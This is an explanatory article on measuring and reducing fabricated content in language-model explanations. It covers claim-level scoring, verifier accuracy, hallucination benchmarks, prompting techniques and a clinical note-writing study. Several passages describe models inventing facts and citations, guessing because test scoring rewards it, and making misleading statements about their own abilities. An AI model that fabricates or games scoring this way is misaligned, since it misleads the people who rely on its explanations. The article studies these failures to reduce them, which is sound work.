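# Reducing fabricated content in language-model explanations by prompting, and checking the explanations at scale

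## What counts as fabrication in an explanation, and how it is measured

A large language model writes text by predicting one word after another, using statistical patterns from a very large body of training text. People ask these models to explain things, such as why a doctor advises against a drug, why a credit-scoring program turned down an application, or how the model itself arrived at an answer. The explanations usually read well, but some of their content is made up, which researchers call *hallucination*. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that by June 2026 listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

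Without retraining the model, developers can deal with fabrication in two ways. They can change the prompt, meaning the instructions and material that go in with the question, so that the model makes up less. Or they can run a *verifier*, a second program or model that accepts or flags each explanation before anyone relies on it. To know whether either works, they need a definition of fabrication and a way to count it. Both choices affect the measured error rate, which on one current benchmark is either 12% or 57% for the same answers, depending on the denominator.

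### Four kinds of reference

An explanation is a text that describes why something is so or how it came about. Checking one requires a *reference*, and there are four main kinds: a source text the explanation should be based on, facts about the world, the numerical output of a tool, and the process by which the model reached its answer. A sentence can match one reference and contradict another.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". The second half of that definition covers some true statements. In the paper's example, the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and a reference text names the author. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts the reference, so it is an *intrinsic* hallucination. Another answer names the right author but adds that she completed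 the manuscript in 1797. The reference doesn't give that date, so the addition is an *extrinsic* hallucination, even though it may well be correct.

Conversely, a summary can match its source and still be wrong, because the source is wrong. For example, if an old leaflet recommends a dose that regulators have since halved, a summary that repeats the old dose matches the leaflet but gives bad medical advice.

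A tool's output might be a bank program's scores for how far each fact about a loan applicant pushed the decision towards refusal. Length of employment scores 0.30 and income scores 0.05, but a letter on file gives low income as the main reason for the refusal. The sentence "low income was the main reason" agrees with the letter but contradicts the scores.

The model's own decision process is the hardest reference to get at. Suppose a prompt contains an exam question about a drug, along with a remark that a professor favours option C. The model picks C and explains that the drug can narrow the airways of people with asthma. That is correct pharmacology. But when someone deletes the remark and runs the question again, the model picks B. The explanation passes the check against the world and lacks *faithfulness*, which means agreement between an explanation and whatever actually produced the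 answer. (The word has a second use in this literature. Alansari and Luqman, following an earlier survey, write of "faithfulness hallucination" when output drifts from the user's instructions or from the supplied text, which is mostly a matter for the source check.)

Checking an explanation for false or unsupported statements also won't reveal an *omission*, which is relevant content that the explanation leaves out. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it to use, the model reported that 8 of the array's 185 microphones had needed replacing. An expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, from which most of the lessons came. The expert also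 noticed that the events were out of order. A model developer who read the same answer noted only that it lacked detail and crucial information.

### Splitting an explanation into claims

Here is a short invented explanation of how aspirin works:

> Aspirin slows clotting by blocking an enzyme in platelets. The effect of one dose lasts about a week, because platelets cannot make new enzyme. It suits both adults and children who have flu.

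A *claim* is one statement that a checker can judge on its own. Splitting the text, and replacing each "it" with the thing it refers to, gives six:

1. Aspirin slows clotting.
2. Aspirin blocks an enzyme in platelets.
3. The effect of one dose lasts about a week.
4. Platelets cannot make new enzyme.
5. Aspirin suits adults who have flu.
6. Aspirin suits children who have flu.

The sixth claim is false and dangerous, because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness, in children with viral infections. The error rate is 1 in 6 per claim (17%), 1 in 3 per sentence (33%) and 1 in 1 per answer (100%). The rate per claim also depends on who splits the answer, since someone who leaves the fifth and sixth claims joined gets 1 in 5. None of these rates reflects that the false claim is also the one most likely to hurt someone.

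The gap between the error rate per claim and the error rate per answer widens as answers get longer. If each of *n* claims is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of claims are wrong, 26% of thirty-claim explanations would contain an error. Real errors cluster, so the formula is only approximate, but published figures also show a gap. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5.2 Thinking model, 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error.

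Older automatic scores skip the splitting and compare words. ROUGE, developed for summaries, counts the words or short word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. BLEU does something similar for translations. If the reference is "Do not give aspirin to children with flu" and a model writes "Give aspirin to children with flu", all six of the model's words are among the reference's eight, and the single-word version of ROUGE is 0.86 out of 1. A correct paraphrase, "Under-16s who have influenza should avoid this drug", shares no word with the reference and scores zero. A fabricated dose or date usually changes one word in a long sentence, so it barely changes the score. Other scores compare learned representations of meaning instead of words, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite work in which both kinds of score correlated only moderately with human judgments of answers.

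Splitting text into claims became the standard alternative after 2023, when Min and colleagues published FActScore, which measures what share of the "atomic" facts in a long text are supported by a knowledge source. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) followed in 2024 and replaced the fixed source with web search. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE uses a model to extract self-contained claims. For each claim, the model then writes five search queries in turn, each taking the earlier results into account, and decides whether the results support the claim.

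SAFE checks claims against only the snippets on a search results page, so it can reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one when a snippet is vaguely worded. Fan and colleagues built a judge (a language model that scores output in place of a human rater) that opens the full pages and PDFs, keeps the roughly 1,500 most relevant words, and searches again if the evidence seems insufficient.

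With any score of this kind, a model can raise its share of correct claims by making fewer and vaguer ones. Fan and colleagues partly address this by sampling a fixed number of claims from each response. That keeps long and short answers comparable, but the score still doesn't penalize omissions.

### How good is the verifier?

A verifier makes mistakes too, and there are two kinds. Suppose one has checked 1,000 claims, of which experts know 100 to be wrong:

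| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags it | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Verifier accepts it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Verifier precision* is the share of flagged claims that are wrong (80 of 120, or 67%). *Detection recall* is the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *miss rate* is the share of accepted claims that are wrong (20 of 880, or 2.3%). The miss rate matters most to someone who reads only accepted explanations. People who repair flagged explanations will care more about precision, because every false alarm wastes their time.

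Precision and the miss rate depend heavily on how many errors there were to find. If the same verifier checks 1,000 claims from a better model, and only 10 are wrong, it catches 8 of them and, at its old rate of false alarms, also flags 44 correct claims. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops to 15%. The miss rate improves to 0.2%, although the verifier is no better. A miss rate therefore needs to be reported with the error rate before checking (10% in the first case and 1% in the second) to show how much the checking achieved.

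Researchers also want to know how closely a verifier agrees with an expert, or one expert with another. In the table above, verifier and experts agree on 940 claims of 1,000. That sounds better than it is, since a verifier that accepted everything would agree on 900. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance if each rater kept the same overall proportion of verdicts but handed them out at random. In the example $p_o$ is 0.94. Chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 for "wrong" plus 0.88 × 0.90 for "right", which comes to 0.804, so kappa is 0.69. For the verifier that accepts everything it is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

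Many papers report only the raw percentage of agreement. Fan and colleagues, for instance, report that their judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a cited source supports a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. These percentages are enough to rank the judges, but not to determine how much of the agreement was due to chance.

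### Why models fabricate

Language models fabricate partly because they generate text by continuing it with probable words. This can produce a fluent sentence whether or not the training text contained the relevant fact, and a specific name or date is often the most natural continuation.

Models seem more likely to fabricate when they know a little about a subject than when they know nothing. Fan and colleagues put 350 short questions to several models, some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer far more readily when the thing did not exist. The suggested explanation is that obscure items leave enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess. Models also repeat earlier mistakes. In the team's longer conversations, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies.

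Kalai and colleagues made a different argument in the 2025 OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. A September 2025 OpenAI blog post, which Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* quotes, also says that most evaluations score models in a way that "encourages guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty".

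The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score. With a penalty of one point, it does so only when *p* is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only when *p* is above 75%.

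The argument is convincing for quizzes but less complete for explanations. A model has no obvious way to leave part of a paragraph blank, and Fan and colleagues saw much less abstention in long open-ended answers than in short ones. A penalty for false facts also does nothing about an explanation whose facts are all true but that misstates how the model got its answer.

### Two benchmarks, very different numbers

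Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark around such a penalty. It consists of short factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and the testing company Artificial Analysis runs it. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. There is also a "hallucination rate", with an unusual denominator:

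$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct.

On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which together imply that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be around 57%. The Gemini models' rate is much lower because they more often leave a question unanswered when they lack the fact.

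A low rate alone does not show that a model is useful, because a program that refused every question would have a rate of zero. On the benchmark's earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Journalists regularly get this denominator wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, which means it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

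HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, is much harder. A model holds a three-turn conversation about a legal case, a research question, a medical guideline or a piece of code, and must cite a source for each factual claim except in the coding questions. The judge counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support what the model took from it, so a true statement with the wrong source fails. Citations are rare in code, so the judge assesses each coding response as a whole and counts it as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package or function call.

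In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result, an average hallucination rate of 30.2%. Without search, it averaged 60.0%. Both averages combine three rates measured per claim with one measured per response. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* also puts the strongest configurations, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search, at about 30%. Both models are much weaker than those of December 2026, so the figures are better evidence about the task than about what current models can do.

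Opus 4.5 was much better at finding real papers than at reporting their contents correctly. On research questions, search cut its bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and cut claims that their source did not support from 83.9% to a still high 29.5%.

| Rate | Model and test | What counts as an error | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | wrong short answer | questions not answered correctly |
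| about 57% | Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | wrong short answer | questions not answered correctly |
| about 12% | Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | wrong short answer | all questions |
| 29.6% | Claude Opus 4.5 with search, HalluHard research questions | missing or unsupportive source | sampled claims |
| 29.0% | Claude Opus 4.5 with search, HalluHard coding | any invented package, import or function call | responses |

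Even identical figures can measure unrelated things. Voss gives Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on AA-Omniscience as 4.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for that model, also listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but on an internal test that seems to measure how often the model makes misleading statements about its own abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed this figure to 2% within hours and lowered the previous model's from 12.2% to 9.4%.

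### The price of reading everything

Experts could check each explanation instead, but this is slow. Fan and colleagues reported that two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and check a little over 120 claims from ten responses, because they had to understand the cited papers first. That is about an hour per response, or five minutes per claim. The benchmark calls for up to 4,500 claims per model, and the team tested 17 model configurations. At the students' pace, the job would have taken about 6,400 hours, more than three years of full-time work, and doctors would cost much more than students. The automatic judge spent about 11 cents on web searches for the ten responses the students checked, plus the fees for the model that did the judging. Experts can also miss errors. The scientists whom Martin-Boyle and colleagues observed were checking answers about their own papers,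 and a structured list of error types still seemed to help them find fabrications and bad citations they had missed.

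## Instructions that change how much a model makes up

The easiest way to reduce fabrication is to change the prompt, which requires no retraining or second model. In published tests, adding one instruction has cut the error rate by between about a quarter and 100%, though some models made fewer errors partly because they answered far fewer questions.

### A plain prompt and a revised one

Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and a pharmacist advises against ibuprofen. The patient might type:

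> Why can't I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?

A hospital that runs its own chatbot could attach the patient leaflet and add instructions:

> Explain to the patient below why people who take lisinopril should avoid ibuprofen. Use only the leaflet. First copy the relevant sentences from the leaflet word for word. Then work out step by step what they mean for this patient. Write the explanation under three headings, "Reason", "What to do" and "Not in the leaflet". If the leaflet gives no reason, write "unknown" under "Reason". The patient's message may contain errors. Point out any drug, test or illness in it that does not seem to exist.

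Putting the leaflet in the prompt makes its wording a more probable continuation than something the model partly memorized in training. Permission to write "unknown" gives the model an acceptable alternative to guessing. Copying the relevant sentences first puts the evidence right before the explanation, and a program can check the copied sentences. Step-by-step work helps when an answer depends on several facts, because the model writes down each intermediate result and can use it for the next one. The headings make it easier to see where information is missing, and the warning at the end counteracts a tendency to accept whatever a question assumes.

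Some of these instructions conflict. A model that relies only on the leaflet will repeat the leaflet's mistakes, and spotting an invented illness takes outside knowledge. A heading like "Reason" encourages a guess unless the prompt also allows "unknown".

### Permission to say "I don't know"

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a typical instruction: "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'".

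An instruction to abstain works well when the answer ought to be in a supplied text. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, of which only ten came with a passage that settled the answer. For the other forty, the passage was missing or unhelpful, or two sources contradicted each other, and the right response was to decline. Without the instruction, the models made up answers to between 30% and 50% of all the questions. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made up none, and GPT-3.5-turbo made up answers to 6%. However, the instruction also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each refuse one of the ten answerable questions, though ten questions are too few to estimate a rate from.

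Models seem to find it harder to judge what they know from memory. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, without any passages. Permission to say "I don't know" lowered the share of wrong answers among those GPT-5 mini gave from 53.3% to 22.0%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the share fell from 44.4% to 32.5%. Per 100 questions, with rounding, the results work out as follows:

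| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" allowed | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" allowed | 48 | 23 | 30 |

The instruction eliminated most of GPT-5 mini's errors but also half of its correct answers. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered only 0.2% of the questions, too few to be useful.

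The I-CALM prompt is meant to make refusals more selective. It asks the model to state its confidence, lists five principles such as truthfulness, and announces a score of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess is worth making only if it has more than a 70% chance of being right. The model never receives any points, and Zong and colleagues do not claim that it does this calculation. Still, announcing the scoring had the strongest effect of the three additions. A simpler method, which withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence, did slightly better on GPT-5 mini and worse on the other two models.

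Step-by-step reasoning may help models decline too. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on medical multiple-choice questions in which "None of the above" replaced the right answer. Reasoning increased how often most models chose that option, by more than it increased their accuracy.

All these tests use short answers, where "I don't know" replaces the whole response. In an explanation, a model has to admit that it doesn't know one part and still explain the rest, which none of these tests measures.

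### Quotations that a program can check

When a prompt asks for exact quotations, a program can check them against the source. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* (Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to search patients' notes for signs of this connective-tissue disorder, which doctors often miss. The model must mark each sign within the original text of the note, and a program then discards any marked words that do not appear in the note exactly. For labels such as "present" or "absent", the software restricts the model to a fixed list, so it cannot invent a category.

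An exact match proves only that the words occur in the note. If a doctor wrote "no evidence of joint hypermobility", the phrase "joint hypermobility" passes the check, but the model might still record the sign as present. Arvan and colleagues will count such mistakes separately, using an expert review of 300 patients' charts, and expect performance figures in early 2027. A strict check can also reject a good quotation because the model corrected a typing error in it.

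Numbers allow a similar check. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* presents a design for a hospital bedside system in which the prompt contains every measurement the model may mention, and a filter rejects any text with a number that isn't in the prompt. This limits fabrication but not misinterpretation, since a summary could correctly give a patient's heart rate as 48 and then call it fast.

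### Vague, misleading and misspelled prompts

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, compared five styles of prompt on five open models, with 100 examples per model from each set of test questions. On average, 38.3% of the responses to vague prompts contained hallucinations, compared with 18.1% for step-by-step prompts. Most of the models, such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. (The abstract also mentions GPT-4, but the list of models in the experiment does not include it.)

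The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because some of it may come from answers, right or wrong, that the prompts contained. The "vague" group includes misleading prompts, such as a question about "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", while the printed example of a step-by-step prompt contains the correct answer, Bern.

The paper's checklist for a clear prompt is more useful. It gives a prompt one point for each of six things specified: the model's role, the task and format, units, dates, permitted sources, and what to do when unsure. For example, "Tell me about the Swiss capital" becomes a request to name one city from memory, or to answer "UNKNOWN" if unsure.

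Shim, Ju and colleagues automated this kind of repair in *Multi-stage Prompt Refinement for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025). A small model first classifies the faults in a user's prompt. Depending on the faults, the system corrects punctuation and capitals, fixes spelling and grammar, or rephrases unclear wording, so that "Tell me about transformers" becomes a question about neural networks rather than the films. If the question still seems unclear, the system adds short definitions of its terms.

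The team tried this with six small models on badly written search queries, some of which it had deliberately damaged further. GPT-3.5-turbo rated how much of each answer was made up, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.81 without repair and between 0.25 and 0.50 with it. But the paper gives the same score without repair for all six models and all three degrees of damage, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from correcting commas and how much from adding definitions.

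Repair can also introduce errors. One of the deliberate misspellings was "GAM" for "GAN", a type of neural network. But GAM is the usual abbreviation for a generalized additive model, a statistical method, so a system that "corrects" it to GAN may answer the wrong question. The added definitions can also be fabricated, since they come from a small model's memory.

### Supplying the missing facts

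Cleaning up a question does not help if the model lacks the facts to answer it. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) compared five strategies at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. They ran each strategy 100 times on one task with GPT-5-chat. The same model then compared each result with the response to a plain prompt for accuracy, clarity and directness.

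| Strategy | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a description to each sensor record | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Split an analysis among four single-task prompts | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Add a glossary of abbreviations | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Regenerate until two successive answers agree | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts, then write from those alone | 34 | 25 | 41 |

The model did not have to guess what the sensor data meant once descriptions were added. A raw record might contain only the code "CHW-V-01" and the value 100. The expanded record identifies the part as a chilled-water valve, gives its normal range as 20–80%, and adds that a reading above 95% for more than five minutes indicates a fault.

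Extracting the facts first made the project plans worse overall because the writing step was not given the original request. The plans were well organised but often omitted requested items, such as monitoring and security. When the team included the original request with the facts, the judge preferred the new version in 8 of 10 runs.

These verdicts don't measure how often the model hallucinates. A model that judges its own output may rate longer answers higher, and the expanded sensor records produced longer answers. A human reviewer read 20 of those results and agreed they were more useful for diagnosis, but found that the judge penalized wordiness somewhat too little. All 100 runs repeat a single task, so they show that the strategy works reliably on that task but not whether it works on others.

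In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 assigned procedure codes to brain surgery reports with different kinds of added context. The number of hallucinated codes, meaning codes that did not exist or that the model misused, ranged from 2 to 105, depending on the context.

### Planted false details

Supplied text can also contain errors. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how six models handle them. They used 300 invented patient cases that doctors had checked, each with one fictitious laboratory test, physical sign or illness. The models responded to the cases in three conditions: with default settings, with a warning, and at a temperature of zero. The team counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the false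 detail.

A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%, according to the preprint *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025). GPT-4o had the best results, with a drop from 53% to 23%. In the Mount Sinai press release that describes the warning, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a senior author says errors fell "nearly in half", but the average reduction was a third.

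Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with GPT-5. Without a warning, it adopted the false detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had, but with a warning the rate was 7.67%. GPT-5 may follow instructions better, which would explain why the warning helped it so much more than it helped GPT-4o.

Every case in the original test contained a false detail, so a model that questioned everything would have scored perfectly. A fair test would also include real but rare diseases, to show how often the warning makes a model doubt something true. An instruction to use only the supplied text would not protect against a planted detail, since the detail is part of that text.

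### Tests on newer models

There is less evidence about models released in 2026. The clearest result on fabrication itself is for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gave roughly half as many wrong answers when it was allowed to say "I don't know". The newest model in the planted-detail tests with a warning is GPT-5, from August 2025. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from February 2026, describes a study in which nine leading models could still repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes.

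Two other recent studies measure unsafe medical choices, which need not involve made-up facts. In *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that brief reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, all but one of which improved. In *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, which covers abnormal cervical screening results, GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 gave better answers when prompts directed them to the official guideline, and the weaker models improved most. Short instructions evidently still change what recent models do, so a warning against false details probably still works, but neither study tested this.

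### Why a lower temperature does not supply facts

Developers sometimes try to reduce fabrication by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The model gives each candidate word a score. If candidate $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $\tau$, the probability of picking it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its highest-scoring option more often, whether or not that option is correct. Suppose a model is choosing between two doses. The wrong one, 50 mg, has a score of 2, and the right one, 25 mg, has a score of 1. The model writes the wrong dose 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. If the scores were swapped, these percentages would apply to the right dose instead.

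In the test with 300 patient cases, setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement. Freeman and colleagues left temperature out of their comparison because adjusting it cannot compensate for missing or outdated knowledge. A low temperature does make output more repeatable, so the bedside system uses 0.2.

Consistent answers can also look more reliable than they are. Hintsanen built a filter that accepted an answer if the model gave nearly the same one several times and the answer's words overlapped with the supplied passage. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the same side each time, and the filter accepted an unjustified answer to 70% of those questions.

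### Automatic prompt optimisation

A developer can have a program search for a good prompt instead of comparing a few by hand. The program starts with a draft prompt, runs it on a set of examples and scores the results. A language model then receives the failures and writes a revised prompt, which the program tests on the same examples. The program keeps whichever prompt scores best and repeats this until the score stops improving.

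For example, a first prompt might produce 40 explanations of leaflets, 12 of which contain an unsupported claim. If most of the 12 involve invented doses, the revised prompt might add "Give a dose only if the leaflet states one". If 7 explanations still fail, the next revision deals with those. People can run the same loop by hand, for instance with doctors marking the errors in each round.

The prompt the program chooses depends on the score. If the score counts only unsupported claims, a prompt that makes the model write "unknown" every time scores best, so the score must also reward relevant content. If a model does the scoring, the program may choose a prompt that produces the long, tidy answers that the scoring model rates highly.

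The winning prompt may have scored well because of luck or peculiarities of the test examples. This is called *overfitting*, where a prompt does better on the test examples than it will on new ones. Suppose 20 prompts each produce errors in 30% of explanations, and each is tested on 20 explanations. If the errors are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one prompt will show two errors or fewer. Its developer would report an error rate of at most 10%, although the prompt is no better than the other 19.

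Overfitting can also happen when someone writes a rule for a specific mistake. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, GPT-5 repeatedly recommended a bone drug on a schedule doctors use for osteoporosis, not cancer. An instruction to use only oncology guidelines would probably have prevented this, but the researchers left out such restrictions because they wanted results closer to ordinary use.

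Freeman and colleagues revised four of their strategies after reading the failures, then retested them on the same tasks with ten runs each. Three scored higher. The fourth, the glossary, fell from 77% to 60%, but with so few runs the drop could easily be chance. Because the retest used the same tasks, it can't show whether the improvements would carry over to new ones.

The usual safeguard is to hold back some examples while developing the prompt. Arvan and colleagues, for instance, will develop their prompts on different examples from those they use for validation. If anyone then revises the prompt in response to the validation results, an unbiased estimate of the error rate requires a fresh set of examples.

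## Clinical notes: eighteen rounds of prompt revision

After a consultation, a doctor writes a note of what the patient reported, what any examination found and what should happen next. Several companies sell AI *scribes* that draft this note from a recording or transcript. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of these companies, Tortus AI, revised its prompts over 18 rounds while doctors marked the errors in each round.

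A consultation note is checked against its source in the same way as an explanation based on a leaflet, even though the note is a summary. Notes also contain small explanations, such as a statement in the assessment that stress is causing the chest pain. The results for omissions apply less well to explanations, because a note should include everything clinically relevant that came up, whereas an explanation only has to include what answers the question.

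### How a round worked

In each round, which the paper calls an experiment, the team collected notes on 25 consultations. Nearly all the transcripts came from *PriMock57* (2022), a set of 57 mock consultations in which seven clinicians saw actors playing patients from case cards. GPT-4 wrote almost all the notes, at a temperature of zero. The average transcript had about 110 sentences and the average note about 29.

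Two doctors then compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. The team's annotation software, CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI), highlighted the closest matches in the other document. When the doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided. The developers used the errors to plan the next prompt. Fifty doctors took part over the 18 rounds.

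The doctors also graded each error. A *major* error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and any other error is *minor*. The team then gave major errors a risk score from 1 to 5 by combining how often an error occurs with how much harm it could do, using a grid adapted from safety rules for medical devices. For example, an error that could kill one patient scores 3 if it occurs in 1% to 10% of notes, and 2 if it occurs in fewer than 1%. A round of 25 notes is too small to establish that an error occurs in fewer than 1% of notes, because a single case is already 4%.

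### What the doctors found

Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those were major. Asgari and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into four types. The examples come from their September 2024 preprint.

| Type | What the model did | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | added something nobody said | an urgent referral to the emergency department | 82 (43%) |
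| Negation | denied something that came up | "No other significant symptoms", though the patient felt tired and hot | 56 (29%) |
| Contextual | mixed up separate topics | mould and dust in the patient's home became a hazard at work | 33 (17%) |
| Causality | supplied a cause | chest pain "possibly stress related", a link the doctor never made | 20 (10%) |

Causality was the rarest type here, but it would probably be more common in explanations, which consist largely of statements about causes. Reviewers are also most likely to disagree about this type. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, had a language model check notes on 100 consultations. It flagged 35.2% of content when the transcript had to state each claim explicitly, and 9.1% when the prompt allowed reasonable medical inferences and the model could consult a medical knowledge base. Human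 annotators flagged 10.4%. The doctors in the Tortus study worked closer to the strict rule. They described one assessment of a chronic cough as accurate but marked it as a minor hallucination because nobody had said it aloud.

The doctors also found 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. In one, a patient with chest pain reported smoking two packs of cigarettes a day, and the note left this out. The 3.45% rate understates how common omissions were, because the denominator includes greetings and small talk that no note should contain.

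Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 17%). But there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

The 1.47% figure averages over good and bad prompts, a round in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and another that used a different set of consultations, so it is not the error rate of any particular prompt. One failed experiment, described below, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

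If hallucinations occurred independently across sentences, about 35% of 29-sentence notes would contain at least one. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports a similar rate for GPT-4 at a San Francisco hospital, where 42 of 100 summaries contained hallucinations and 47 left out something relevant.

### Two prompts compared

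The paper prints the prompts from Experiments 3 and 8 in full. Both tell GPT-4 to add nothing that isn't in the transcript and to write "NOT MENTIONED" where information is missing. They differ in at least five ways:

| | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | a "highly accurate" assistant whose every decision is "life or death" | an assistant |
| Template | reason for appointment, history, observations, plan | the standard SOAP note (subjective, objective, assessment, plan) |
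| Missing information | "NOT MENTIONED" | also "unknown" for the status of a problem, and no empty sections |
| Causes | only those the doctor states | no separate rule |
| Style | first person, very concise, bullet points | also very detailed, with all important negative findings, drug allergies, exact quantities and a fixed format for medicines |

Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and minor ones rose from 5 to 7, so the total went from 9 to 8. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and minor omissions from 114 to 74. Asgari and colleagues credit the structured prompt, the new style rules and the "unknown" option for the improvements, and describe the drop in major hallucinations as a 75% reduction. They reported the rise in minor hallucinations in the preprint but don't mention it in the text of the journal article.

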